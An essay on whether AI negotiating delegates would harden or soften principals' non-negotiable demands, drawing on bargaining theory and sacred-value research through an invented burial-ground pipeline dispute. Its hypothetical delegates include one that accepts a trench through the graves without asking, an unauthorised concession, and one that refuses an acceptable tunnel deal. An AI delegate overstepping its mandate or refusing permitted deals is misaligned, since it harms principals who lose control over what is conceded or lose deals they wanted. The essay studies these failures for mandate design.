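# Whether AI delegates would harden or moderate their principals' non-negotiable demands

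## The question and the terms it needs

People and states say they will not give up certain things for any payment. A family may refuse to sell a grave, and a government may refuse to discuss the status of a holy city. Researchers call the value behind such a demand a sacred value, or sometimes a protected value, meaning that its holder treats exchanging it for money or convenience as forbidden. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes AI agents that are beginning to negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for individuals. The question is whether a non-negotiable demand would harden or moderate if such an agent did the bargaining.

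An AI delegate may harden a demand by taking the word "never" literally and refusing where the person would eventually have found a way to yield, or moderate it by treating every clause as negotiable and conceding something over which the person would have walked out. The instructions may also convey the person's position well enough for the agent to refuse what the person would refuse and accept the rest. There is little evidence that covers both AI agents and sacred values. Most of the relevant experiments concern prices, limits or simulated crises, so anything they suggest about sacred values is an inference.

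### Bargaining through a delegate

The principal is the person, group or state for whom a negotiator acts. An AI delegate is an AI agent that makes and accepts offers on the principal's behalf. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) separates delegates from weaker forms of help in an experiment in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The "advisor" recommended a move, which the player could revise. The "coach" commented on a move the player had already drafted. The "delegate" made the move itself, and the player could see its reasons but could not veto or change the move. The veto matters a good deal for sacred values, because a person who reads a recommendation to sell a burial ground can still say no.

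A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a large language model and carries out the model's replies as actions, such as making or accepting an offer. Its instructions are written in the system prompt, which the program places before the text of the negotiation.

The mandate is what the principal has told the delegate it may accept, must refuse and must refer back. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires at least that the principal's own act of authorisation creates the record of the mandate, and that the principal can revoke it. Even a thermostat setting can meet this condition. The paper also points out that delegation can fail early, when the delegate translates the mandate into its own working aims, because its interpretation may differ from what the principal meant.

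In Liu's benchmark, the agent receives its mandate in a system prompt that sets two thresholds. The agent may accept an offer without asking if it meets the more demanding threshold, must never accept one worse than the less demanding threshold, and has to ask the principal about anything in between. Some prompts also name documents that the agent may share only with consent. In each of up to ten turns, the agent writes a message and can take one action from a fixed list, which includes proposing, accepting, rejecting and asking the principal. This format works for a refund but fits a sacred demand badly, because there is no figure to enter as the less demanding threshold and the principal may not know in advance which arrangements would violate the demand.

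Liu's lower threshold is a reservation value, the worst terms a party would accept rather than have no deal. It depends on what the party can do without a deal. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, describes the best available alternative, such as going to court or taking a strike, as the minimum standard for judging a possible deal.

The two sides' reservation values mark out the bargaining range, the set of deals that both prefer to no deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two parties can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so neither should take less than $30, and any split that gives each party between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight. In general, if the prize is worth 1, side A wins with probability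 *p*, and the sides' costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to fighting. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs. This assumes that neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they wish.

Ratification is the principal's acceptance or rejection of a deal after the delegate has reached it. Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), applies the word to any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs. Examples include a United States Senate vote on a treaty and trade unions' refusal to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. The people at home can only accept or reject the agreement, because any amendment reopens the talks. Unlike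 a mandate, which limits the delegate beforehand, ratification gives the principal the final decision, provided the delegate has not already bound the principal.

### A dispute over a burial ground

In an invented example, a water company wants to lay a pipeline through a valley that contains a community's burial ground. The project is worth 100 to the company if it is built and nothing otherwise. Every route takes some pasture, for which the community wants at least 30. A surface route through the burial ground adds no further cost, a tunnel beneath it adds 45, and a detour around it adds 80. If the community bargained in person, it would refuse the surface route at any price. It would accept the tunnel only if the company publicly recognised the ground as the community's and apologised for past damage.

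| Route | Extra cost | Most the company can pay | Least the community wants for pasture | Range of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface route, with the burial ground ignored | 0 | 100 | 30 | 30 to 100 |
| Tunnel, with recognition and apology | 45 | 55 | 30 | 30 to 55 |
| Detour | 80 | 20 | 30 | None |

The widest range, 30 to 100, exists only if one ignores the graves. The detour avoids them, but the most the company can pay is 10 less than the community wants for its pasture. The tunnel is the remaining option, but without the recognition and the apology, the community would refuse 55 as readily as 30. Recognition and apology are symbolic concessions, acts in which the giver gives up something sacred and the receiver gains little or nothing material. The table simplifies by assigning them no cost to the company, and it assumes that they work, which has some support from research on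 real disputes.

Stakes like the burial ground worry bargaining theorists because a good that the parties cannot divide or compensate for can leave no deal that both prefer to conflict. Fearon accepts this as a coherent explanation of war between rational states but doubts that it often applies. He argues that most disputes have several dimensions and that states can usually create intermediate deals by paying money, linking issues or taking turns. Even the rival candidates for the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War could in principle have alternated, although convention and domestic politics made that unworkable. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further. If fighting wins a side the prize with probability *p* and destroys a fraction *d* of its value, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that side. An agreed lottery at the same odds is worth *p*, which is more,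 and the other side gains in the same way. On this view, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting always exists, but they may be unable to commit to the result. Both replies rely on payment or chance, though, and people who hold a burial ground sacred may find a lottery over the graves as offensive as a price for them. Surveyors could easily divide this ground, but the community's refusal of compensation makes it indivisible as a stake and removes the widest range in the table.

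Suppose the community gives an AI delegate a mandate to negotiate fair terms for the valley and not to let the company disturb the burial ground. One possible delegate treats the valley as pasture, compares payments and accepts the surface route for 65, the middle of the range. The community receives 35 more than its minimum for the pasture, but a trench runs through the graves. This is an unauthorised concession, meaning one that the delegate makes outside its mandate and without asking.

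Another delegate takes "disturb" to cover any work on or under the ground, so it rejects both the tunnel and the surface route. Since the detour has no bargaining range, the talks end without a deal. The graves are safe, but the community loses a payment and an apology it would have accepted.

A more inquisitive delegate asks the community whether anything would make digging beneath the ground tolerable. It learns about the two conditions and puts them to the company. It then settles on the tunnel for 42.5, the middle of that range, with recognition and an apology.

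### Hardening, moderation and the benchmark

A delegate hardens its principal's position when it refuses a deal that the principal would have accepted in person, and moderates it when it accepts a deal that the principal would have refused. The delegate that rejected the tunnel hardened the community's position, and the one that sold the surface route moderated it. "Moderation" is not a term of praise here, since the principal may later endorse the deal or be appalled by it.

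A single delegate can both harden and moderate its principal's demands in the same negotiation. An agent that looks only at money might turn down the tunnel with an apology at 35 because it is holding out for the surface route at 65, even though the community wanted the first deal and would never have signed the second.

Other benchmarks rank the three delegates differently. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, measures whether agents advance their principals' economic interests and compares them with a theoretical equilibrium. In money alone, the surface route creates joint gains of 70, the tunnel 25 and the failed talks nothing, so the delegate that sold the ground ranks first. Liu instead measures agents against the mandate. An agent succeeds if it reaches a deal within the mandate where one exists, walks away where none does, and breaches no duty of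 loyalty, authority or confidentiality along the way. Had the community written "no work on or under the burial ground", the delegate that rejected the tunnel would have passed this test. It would also have hardened the demand, since the community's own negotiators would have taken the tunnel once they heard the apology. An obedient agent can therefore harden a demand whenever its principals write stricter instructions than they would follow themselves. The right comparison for measuring what delegation changes is the principal negotiating in person.

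The term "non-negotiable" is hard to apply because people sometimes yield on demands they have called absolute. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) had 212 graduate business students role-play a dispute between a logging company and a tribe that held the land sacred. Before the talks, some students wrote a passionate statement of the principles at stake, while others wrote an ordinary plan. Pairs that failed to agree would go to court, where both sides believed they had a 25% chance of losing in some pairs and a 75% chance in others. Among pairs with the 25% chance, 21% of those who had written about principles reached no deal, against 4% of the others. Among pairs with the 75% chance, the figures were 0% and 8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tenbrunsel and colleagues suggest the label "pseudo-sacred"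 for issues that people treat as sacred when they have a good alternative to a deal but trade when they don't.

That evidence is only suggestive. The students playing the tribe had no ancestors in the forest, and they lost 800 points for each grove the company clear-cut, so the exercise itself treated the sacred land as something they could trade for points.

In the first experiment of *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting all the trees in an old-growth forest. In 57% of the answers, students said that no benefit could ever justify the act. When the interviewer asked for counterexamples, the students could think of one for about half of these absolute answers, but they changed only about a tenth of them. Baron and Leshner did not study behaviour, but they note that people who act against a value may regret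 the act rather than revise the value. This further complicates the benchmark, because a principal may later regret a deal they would have accepted at the table.

A claim that a delegate hardens or moderates a demand has to specify the principal's alternatives to a deal. In the example, the community could refuse the surface route because no deal meant no pipeline. If its members expected a court to impose that route anyway, they might accept the tunnel without an apology. A delegate that still insisted on the apology would then be harder than its principal, although the same insistence would have been faithful when the community could refuse. Ideally, such a claim would also rest on a comparison between similar principals, some bargaining in person and others through a delegate, because the same community can't negotiate over the same valley for the first time in both ways.

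## What makes a demand non-negotiable

The community in the burial-ground example refuses every payment for the surface route but will accept a tunnel once the company recognises the ground and apologises. Anyone who wants an AI delegate to hold that position must first know what kind of refusal it is. Psychologists have described such refusals as bans on comparing certain things and as bans on doing certain things.

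### Forbidden comparisons

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, so its members must not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. The value need not be religious, and the paper's examples include racial equality and individual autonomy. Tetlock and colleagues add that the definition covers what a community declares, which its members' choices may not match.

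A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good such as money. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) apply the term to mental comparisons as well as transactions. They argue that some values lose their standing when people weigh them against others, or, in their words, "to compare is to destroy". On this view, a parent who works out what sum would make up for the loss of a child has already failed as a parent. A tragic trade-off is a choice between two sacred values, such as one life and another, and people find it painful but permissible. A routine trade-off, such as paying for a house, involves only ordinary goods.

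Fiske and Tetlock use four models of social relations to explain which trade-offs are taboo. Under communal sharing, members of a group hold something in common and keep no accounts. Authority ranking puts people or claims in order, equality matching balances like against like, and market pricing converts everything into ratios. A trade-off becomes taboo when someone values a thing by a model that does not govern it, and people usually react worst when someone applies market pricing to a communal relationship. Cultures and political groups differ in which model they apply to which things. When Tetlock and colleagues asked American students about markets in organs, votes and adoption rights, conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, while the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, barely minded. A delegate therefore can't tell from the object alone whether its principal holds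 it sacred.

In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues tested whether merely thinking about a taboo trade-off attracts blame. They gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a dying five-year-old, or use the money for equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he made it only after long thought. The story's outcome also varied. Participants rated the decision and their feelings about it, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

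| What Robert does | Outrage if he decides quickly | Outrage if he decides after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants expressed almost no outrage when Robert saved Johnny quickly, but their outrage score more than doubled when he did so after long thought, although the boy lived and the hospital paid in both stories. In the tragic version, long thought reduced outrage, apparently because participants took it as a sign of respect. Participants who read that Robert had thought for a long time about the taboo choice were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who read that he had made it quickly (5.33 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral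 cleansing, an effort to reaffirm a value after encountering a threat to it.

The participants judged a fictional administrator and had nothing at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of what people condemn in others than of what they would refuse themselves. Still, a delegate that calculates what the graves are worth and then rejects the company's money has done roughly what Robert did in the version where he decided slowly, and it may leave a written record of the calculation. The experiment did not test whether people would blame a machine or its principal for this.

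### Forbidden acts

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, and that people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results. Baron and Leshner give the example of people who say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. Such people also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Ritov and Baron (1999) report in *Protected values and omission bias* that these people are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. The evidence on this last point conflicts, since *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* links protected values more often to a duty to act than to a prohibition on acting.

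This disagreement matters for the burial ground. If talks fail and a court imposes the surface route, the community will have sold and signed nothing, so it will not have broken any rule against taking part in destroying the graves. But if it also feels a duty to protect them, it will have failed in that duty and might have done better to accept the tunnel. The sentence "we will never give up the burial ground" fits both positions, so a delegate given only that sentence would have to guess which one the community holds.

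### Prices, indivisible goods and bluffs

A very high price can look like a sacred value as long as nobody offers it. A community with a price of 150 would refuse 100 for the surface route, the most the company can pay, just as a community with a sacred value would. As offers rise, a seller with a price should become more willing, or at least no less willing, whereas the holder of a sacred value may become more hostile.

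*Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey in which Palestinians judged a "martyr's" family that asked for financial compensation. Each respondent read about a request for 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. Respondents generally found the request unacceptable, and more so when the sum was larger. In ordinary trade, a larger payment usually makes giving something up more acceptable. But the respondents were judging someone else's request, so a dislike of greed may explain part of the result.

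Refusing money is also weak evidence by itself, because someone who turns down money for a crime may just not want to commit one. Before the study in *Omission and Compromise* (Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues, 2020), the researchers tried out an existing questionnaire on 23 Italian students. It asked how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog. The students objected that some of the acts were crimes or plain cruelty.

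Robert's two dilemmas show that whether something can be physically divided is separate from whether people will accept trading it. In the tragic version, the single liver can save only one boy, yet participants accepted that Robert had to choose. In the taboo version, the $1,000,000 is easily divided, yet spending it on the hospital caused the most outrage. Many people would accept a lottery between the two boys, but one between Johnny's life and new equipment would seem grotesque, even though it would be just as easy to run.

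A bluff is hardest to identify when the party eventually signs. Suppose the community says it will never allow digging, then accepts the tunnel for 42.5 with recognition and an apology. The company's negotiators may think the community was bluffing. They could have checked by offering 55, the most they can pay, without recognition or an apology. This community would refuse that offer, whereas a bluffer would take the extra 12.5. Baron and Leshner accept that negotiators often claim protected values as a ploy. They suspect that "non-negotiable" demands shift more easily in bargaining than in survey answers, because both sides expect some initial exaggeration. They also think that some of these claims are honest when made but may still change under questioning.

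### The sceptical case

Much evidence suggests that absolute refusals are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, kill a few consumers or wipe out a wild plant. In some cases, respondents said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or not at all. They still approved it in 43% of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10,000,000. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it 7.5% of the time.

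Small amounts had a similar effect. In a further experiment, Baron and Leshner varied the number of harmful events, such as species lost or square miles of old forest cut, from 1 to 125. The number should not matter to people who hold a value absolutely, but it affected respondents' answers about protected values as much as their answers about other values. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". Asking for counterexamples changed few answers in the student interviews but had a clearer effect in a later experiment. The share of acts that respondents ruled out whatever the benefit fell from 48% to 34% among those for which the researchers requested counterexamples, and stayed at 46% to 47% among the rest.

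Describing a trade-off differently can also weaken a refusal. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it when someone presents it as routine or tragic. Ritov and Baron found that some people would sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but were less willing to do so for a gain. Some researchers have concluded from such results that sacred values are "pseudosacred", and that people compromise once they would lose enough by holding out or gain enough by yielding.

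That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Many of the questions concerned acts remote from the respondents' lives, and some refusals held even when the researchers offered ways out. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, the answer sheet listed exceptions and qualifications, yet in 38% of cases respondents still said they could imagine no situation in which the act was acceptable. In *No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people with strong protected values gave the same answers whether the researchers described outcomes positively or negatively, while people with few such values were easily swayed by the framing. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports field experiments on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in which offers of money increased opposition among people who ruled out a concession whatever the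 benefit.

The results on low probabilities can also be read more mildly. Baron and Leshner themselves suggest that their respondents may have treated very small probabilities as zero, and everyone has to ignore some risks to get through the day. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that people seem to act as if their protected values had infinite utility, but doubt that this idea is even coherent. If losing a grave were infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it would be infinitely bad too, and the community could never let a delivery van drive past the cemetery.

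They also suggest measuring trade-offs at low stakes and scaling up, though they leave open whether people would accept the result. Suppose the community lets the company drill a test hole nearby for a payment of 0.04, knowing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking a grave. Dividing 0.04 by 1/1,000 gives a price of 40 for striking a grave with certainty. The arithmetic is correct, but the community never agreed to sell a grave for 40 and would probably be horrified to learn that its decision had been used to put a price on one.

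Some new descriptions of a deal change its terms as well as its wording. Tetlock and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people softened their opposition to organ sales once convinced that the sales would save lives, that poor patients would get help to buy organs, and that poverty would force nobody to sell. A market with those protections differs from an unregulated one, so a person can accept it and still reject the unregulated one without contradiction.

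A real refusal should differ from a posture in how it responds to changes in the offer and the circumstances. A posture should soften as the payment grows or the alternative to a deal gets worse, as it did among the business students who role-played the logging dispute. A real refusal should persist despite larger payments and some hardship for the person refusing, while remaining open to terms that respect the value, such as an apology. Yielding under pressure does not prove that a refusal was a posture, since people may give up something they hold sacred when the alternative is ruin, and regret it afterwards. These tests require either a history of offers or a conversation with the principal, and a mandate containing only the word "never" provides neither.

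### Four ways to instruct an agent

Whoever writes the mandate must therefore decide what "never" means. One way is to give the sacred thing a finite weight and let the agent add it to everything else. Suppose the agent subtracts 30 from any payment for the pasture and another 40, the amount implied by the test hole, if a trench goes through the burial ground. It counts a tunnel as harmless to the burial ground. The tunnel at a payment of 45 then scores 45 − 30 = 15, and the surface route at a payment of *p* scores *p* − 70, so the agent sells the burial ground once *p* exceeds 85.

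The company has a reason to make such an offer. The tunnel leaves it with 100 − 45 − 45 = 10, while the surface route leaves it with 100 − *p*, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is below 90. At any payment between 85 and 90, the company earns more than from the tunnel and the agent gets a better score.

A larger weight narrows this gap, which closes at 45, the extra cost of the tunnel. But if the tunnel proves impossible and the agent must choose between the surface route and no deal, a weight of 45 lets it accept the surface route for any payment above 75. Only a weight of at least 70 blocks every payment the company can afford, and even 70 would be too low if the pipeline were worth 200. Any finite weight sets a price on the graves, so it protects them only as long as nobody can pay that price.

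Under lexical priority, the agent ranks deals by the harm they do to the burial ground and considers money only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No payment can then buy the surface route. Fiske and Tetlock associate such rules with authority ranking, as when federal law takes precedence over state law. But if failed talks carry a 1 in 1,000 chance that a court will impose the surface route, the agent would remove that risk by accepting the detour without payment, even though the community wants at least 30 for the pasture it would give up.

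Having the agent ignore risks below a very low threshold would prevent this. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes such thresholds as widespread in US risk regulation. But they create a loophole, because the company could split one serious risk into a long series of small ones, each below the threshold.

A rule that forbids an action is simpler to write. Under the rule "nothing may touch the ground", the agent rejects the surface route at any payment, but it also rejects the tunnel, so the talks fail as they did for the delegate that read "disturb" too broadly. At a payment of 45, the tunnel would have left the community 15 better off. A narrower rule, "nobody may dig into the ground from above", permits the tunnel, but it also lets the agent accept a tunnel with no apology, which the community would have refused. Both rules limit only what the agent may agree to, so neither helps it decide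 whether to risk a court case that could end with a trench.

The last option makes the rule depend on how the parties describe the exchange. The mandate might say "accept no money for the graves, but accept payment for the pasture". This is closest to how the community thinks, because the same 42.5 is acceptable as rent for grazing land but insulting as a fee for digging under the dead. But the company writes many of the descriptions. It could call the surface route a "relocation and memorial programme" and attach the whole payment to the pasture, and an agent that relies on these labels would accept. New descriptions can also help honest parties reach a deal they will stand by, so a mandate that bans all of them could block such deals.

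The table below compares the community's own answers with those of agents that accept any deal their instructions rate above no deal. It assumes that the lexical agent counts all digging as harm and that the company labels every payment as rent for pasture.

| Who decides | Surface route for 88 | Tunnel for 45, with recognition and apology | Tunnel for 55, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community in person | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
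| Agent with a weight of 40 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Agent with lexical priority | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Agent told "nothing may touch the ground" | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Agent told "nobody may dig into the ground from above" | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Agent that goes by the description | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

None of the agents matches the community, even though each applies its instructions correctly. The way a demand is represented can by itself harden or moderate it before bargaining begins. The instructions of the agents that allow a tunnel also omit the apology, so these agents rank a tunnel for 55 without an apology above a tunnel for 45 with one. Adjusting the weight or the ban would not fix this.

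## Payments and symbolic concessions in disputes over sacred values

There is some evidence that people in real disputes, like the burial-ground community, can reject money and still respond to a symbolic concession. Most of it comes from field experiments that Ginges and colleagues published in 2007, with respondents who held sacred values in a violent dispute that affected their lives. But the respondents only reacted to deals that the researchers described, without bargaining or using AI delegates.

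### Six hypothetical peace deals

Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller Islamist ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the respondents opposed the compromises they were asked about, so the researchers asked them whether any benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise. They called those who said no "moral absolutists". Among the settlers, 46% ruled out ever giving up part of the Land of Israel. More than 80% of the refugees treated the refugees' right to return to their former homes as sacred, and 54% of the students treated both that right and Jerusalem as sacred.

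The researchers then randomly divided each sample into thirds. One third judged a "taboo" deal, which gave up something the absolutists held sacred in exchange for peace. Another third judged the same deal with a material benefit added. The last third judged a version that instead added a concession by the other side of something it held sacred.

In one experiment with settlers, the taboo deal required Israel to leave 99% of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state, without taking in any refugees. In the version with a payment, the United States would also give Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the symbolic version, the Palestinians would instead give up any claim to their right of return, which was described as sacred to them. Since the taboo deal already kept the refugees out of Israel, this concession gave the settlers almost nothing in practice.

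The added benefits made settlers and students who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as ordinary bargaining theory would predict, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Two of the six deals offered a life of peace and prosperity rather than money, so the absolutists were not just objecting to cash.

Symbolic concessions made the absolutists less hostile. Ginges and colleagues illustrate this with one extreme reaction from each sample:

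| Absolutists | Extreme reaction | Change in the odds after a symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Intense anger and disgust at the deal | × 0.518 |
| Settlers | Intense support for a violent response | × 0.25 |
| Refugees | "Joy" at hearing of a suicide attack | × 0.519 |

Odds are the number of people who react in some way divided by the number who don't. If 40 out of 100 students had been intensely angry at the taboo deal, the odds would have been 40 to 60, and multiplying them by 0.518 would leave about 26 intensely angry students. The settlers' factor would reduce the same 40 to about 14. The three factors describe different reactions, so they don't show that settlers responded more strongly than students, and being less angry at a deal doesn't mean accepting it.

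There is less evidence on apologies than on symbolic concessions in general. Only one of the six deals included an apology. In that deal, which was put to the students, Israel apologised and recognised the Palestinians' right to a state. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes the concession to the refugees as an Israeli apology, but in the 2007 wordings Israel either renounced its sacred right to the West Bank or symbolically recognised the right of return. The burial-ground community asks for both recognition and an apology, and these experiments can't show whether either would be enough alone.

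### What leaders asked for

Leaders wanted more than the survey respondents did. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) reports interviews with 14 people in Syria, the Palestinian territories and Israel, including leaders of the main parties to the conflict. Musa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added American aid for rebuilding, he rejected the proposal more sharply, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He called an Israeli apology important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

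Binyamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition in Israel, said he would seriously consider a two-state solution if all the major Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to an independent state in the region. He also wanted new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. Atran and colleagues conclude that leaders require a symbolic concession before serious talks, which must then deal with material issues. The burial-ground community likewise wants both an apology and at least 30 for its pasture.

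These interviews are weaker evidence than the survey experiments. Each survey respondent saw only one version of a deal. The leaders each heard all the versions, so they could compare them and choose answers that suited a public position. Atran accepts that the leaders may have been posturing.

Their answers also show a problem of sequence, because each man wanted the other side to make the painful statement first. Ghazi Hamad, then spokesman for the Hamas-led Palestinian government, said that Israel should apologise for the events of 1948, and then the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

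A symbolic concession can also make money that would have looked like a bribe acceptable as reparation. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes how the new state of Israel desperately needed money but refused to seek compensation directly from West Germany for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly declared its contrition. In September 1951, after serious negotiation over the text, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the immense suffering of the Jews in a speech to the German parliament. He also claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod call the concession half-hearted, but it was enough to begin a reconciliation, and reparations followed.

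Atran and Axelrod recommend seven ways to reframe a sacred claim, which means changing how people understand or apply it without asking them to abandon it.

| Way to reframe the claim | One of their examples |
|---|---|
| Drop outmoded claims | Hamas could stop endorsing *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and Israel could disown the slogan that Palestine was a land without people |
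| Use the ambiguity of the value | The United States demanded Japan's "unconditional surrender" but let the Emperor keep his title |
| Shift the context | Hamas leaders proposed a *hudna*, a truce renewable for decades, while still refusing to recognise Israel |
| Put one value first for now | David Ben Gurion accepted a partition that left out Jerusalem in order to gain a state |
| Show respect | American table tennis players visited China in 1971 and lost match after match in a sport that carried national prestige there |
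| Apologise for what one sincerely regrets | Adenauer acknowledged the suffering of the Jews |
| Reframe responsibility | Israel blamed both Hamas and its rival Fatah for rockets from Gaza in 2008, but could have blamed only Hamas, which controlled the territory |

The people who hold a sacred value can change what it requires of them by dropping a claim, reinterpreting it, postponing it or putting another value first. A negotiator can suggest such a change but can't make it for them, so an AI delegate that decided on its own that "the burial ground" meant only the marked graves would probably be making an unauthorised concession. Even people with the authority to make the change may need a long time. Atran and Axelrod cite John Alderdice, a mediator in Northern Ireland, who said that the parties there needed nine years of back-and-forth before they could renounce such claims.

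Most of the examples are historical cases that Atran and Axelrod chose because they illustrate the advice, and some are proposals that nobody had tried. The examples make the methods plausible but can't show how often the methods work.

### Why symbolic concessions might work

Ginges and colleagues predicted their result from a preference for equal losses. They expected absolutists to object less to giving up something sacred if their adversary suffered a comparable loss, even if the absolutists gained nothing practical from it. This fits the settlers' deal well, because the Palestinians renounced the right of return without acknowledging any Jewish claim to the West Bank. Atran now calls the symbolic version a tragic trade-off, which fits the earlier psychology but does not explain why the adversary's loss should make one's own permissible.

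Another explanation is that the concession recognises the receiver's standing. Someone who offers an apology or an acknowledgement treats the other side as people with a legitimate claim, while someone who offers money treats the claim as something for sale. This would explain why the payment insults people and the concession relieves them. It also fits the table tennis visit, in which the Americans lost nothing they cared much about. Atran and Axelrod advise negotiators to look for gestures that mean a lot to the other side and little to their own, which would make no sense if equal loss were essential.

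Concessions may also be evidence of intent. A government that accepts political damage to recognise its enemy's claim may seem more likely to keep its promises. Ariel Merari, formerly Israel's chief hostage negotiator, told Atran and colleagues that negotiations have no chance unless each side believes the other will recognise its existential concerns. He argued that such recognition could turn other sacred issues into practical ones. After the Palestine Liberation Organization recognised Israel, for example, he said most Israelis stopped seeing rule over the West Bank as existential.

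Later survey experiments suggest that this change was at best incomplete. *Contested Ground* (Manekin, Grossman and Mitts, 2018) found that a substantial segment of Israel's Jewish population was attached to the West Bank for intangible reasons. This segment included people who voted for centrist and moderate right-wing parties, as well as far-right voters.

Failed apologies suggest that people look for signs of sincerity. In 2004, the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologised to Iraqis abused by guards at Abu Ghraib prison, but he blamed a few wayward soldiers, and many people in the Arab and Muslim world dismissed the apology. China rejected Japan's repeated apologies for wartime atrocities when Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi visited a shrine that honours convicted war criminals among the war dead. Both cases fit the explanation from recognition as well as the one from intent,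 because an insincere apology gives the victims no recognition.

The 2007 data are weak evidence against the intent explanation. Symbolic concessions did not seem to make respondents more confident that a deal would succeed peacefully, or that it would lead to peace or a Palestinian state. If the concessions had worked by making promises more believable, that confidence should have risen. The result doesn't rule out intent, though, because respondents may have read a concession as a sign of goodwill while still expecting extremists or later governments to wreck the deal.

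Each explanation implies that a negotiator for the burial-ground community should seek a different concession. If equal loss matters most, the negotiator should ask the company to give up something it cherishes. If recognition matters most, the negotiator should seek a public statement that the ground belongs to the community. If evidence of intent matters most, the company might have to transfer the legal title before it starts digging. The experiments can't separate these effects because most of their deals combined a loss to the adversary with an acknowledgement of the respondents' claim. An experiment that varied the loss and the acknowledgement independently could separate them, and its result would help people write mandates regardless of whether a machine can deliver such a concession.

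### How far the finding holds

Random assignment is the main strength of the 2007 experiments, since absolutists who read about a payment should otherwise have resembled those who did not. The comparison between absolutists and everyone else is less reliable. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to hold a sacred value, so the two groups may also have differed in religion, politics or experience of the conflict.

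Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. When the difference falls in that direction, a one-tailed test halves the *p*-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large by chance if there is no real effect. Most of their *p*-values would stay below the usual limit of 0.05 if doubled. The exception is the *p*-value for the effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' support for violence, which was about 0.06 even with a one-tailed test. The factor of 0.25 in the table above covers only the most intense support, so it makes the effect on settlers look more certain than the comparison of averages does.

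The deals were hypothetical, and some of the questions about violence asked people to predict how much of it their own group would support. Ginges and colleagues argue that these opinions still matter because a shift of a few percentage points can decide an election. In the 2006 Palestinian election, Hamas won 57% of the seats with 44% of the vote to Fatah's 41%. Atran reports a case closer to a real offer, in which researchers presented settlers in Gaza with the compensation that the Israeli government was then offering them to leave. The settlers said they became more willing to use violence against their own government. No experiment here tracks what happens when negotiators make and answer offers.

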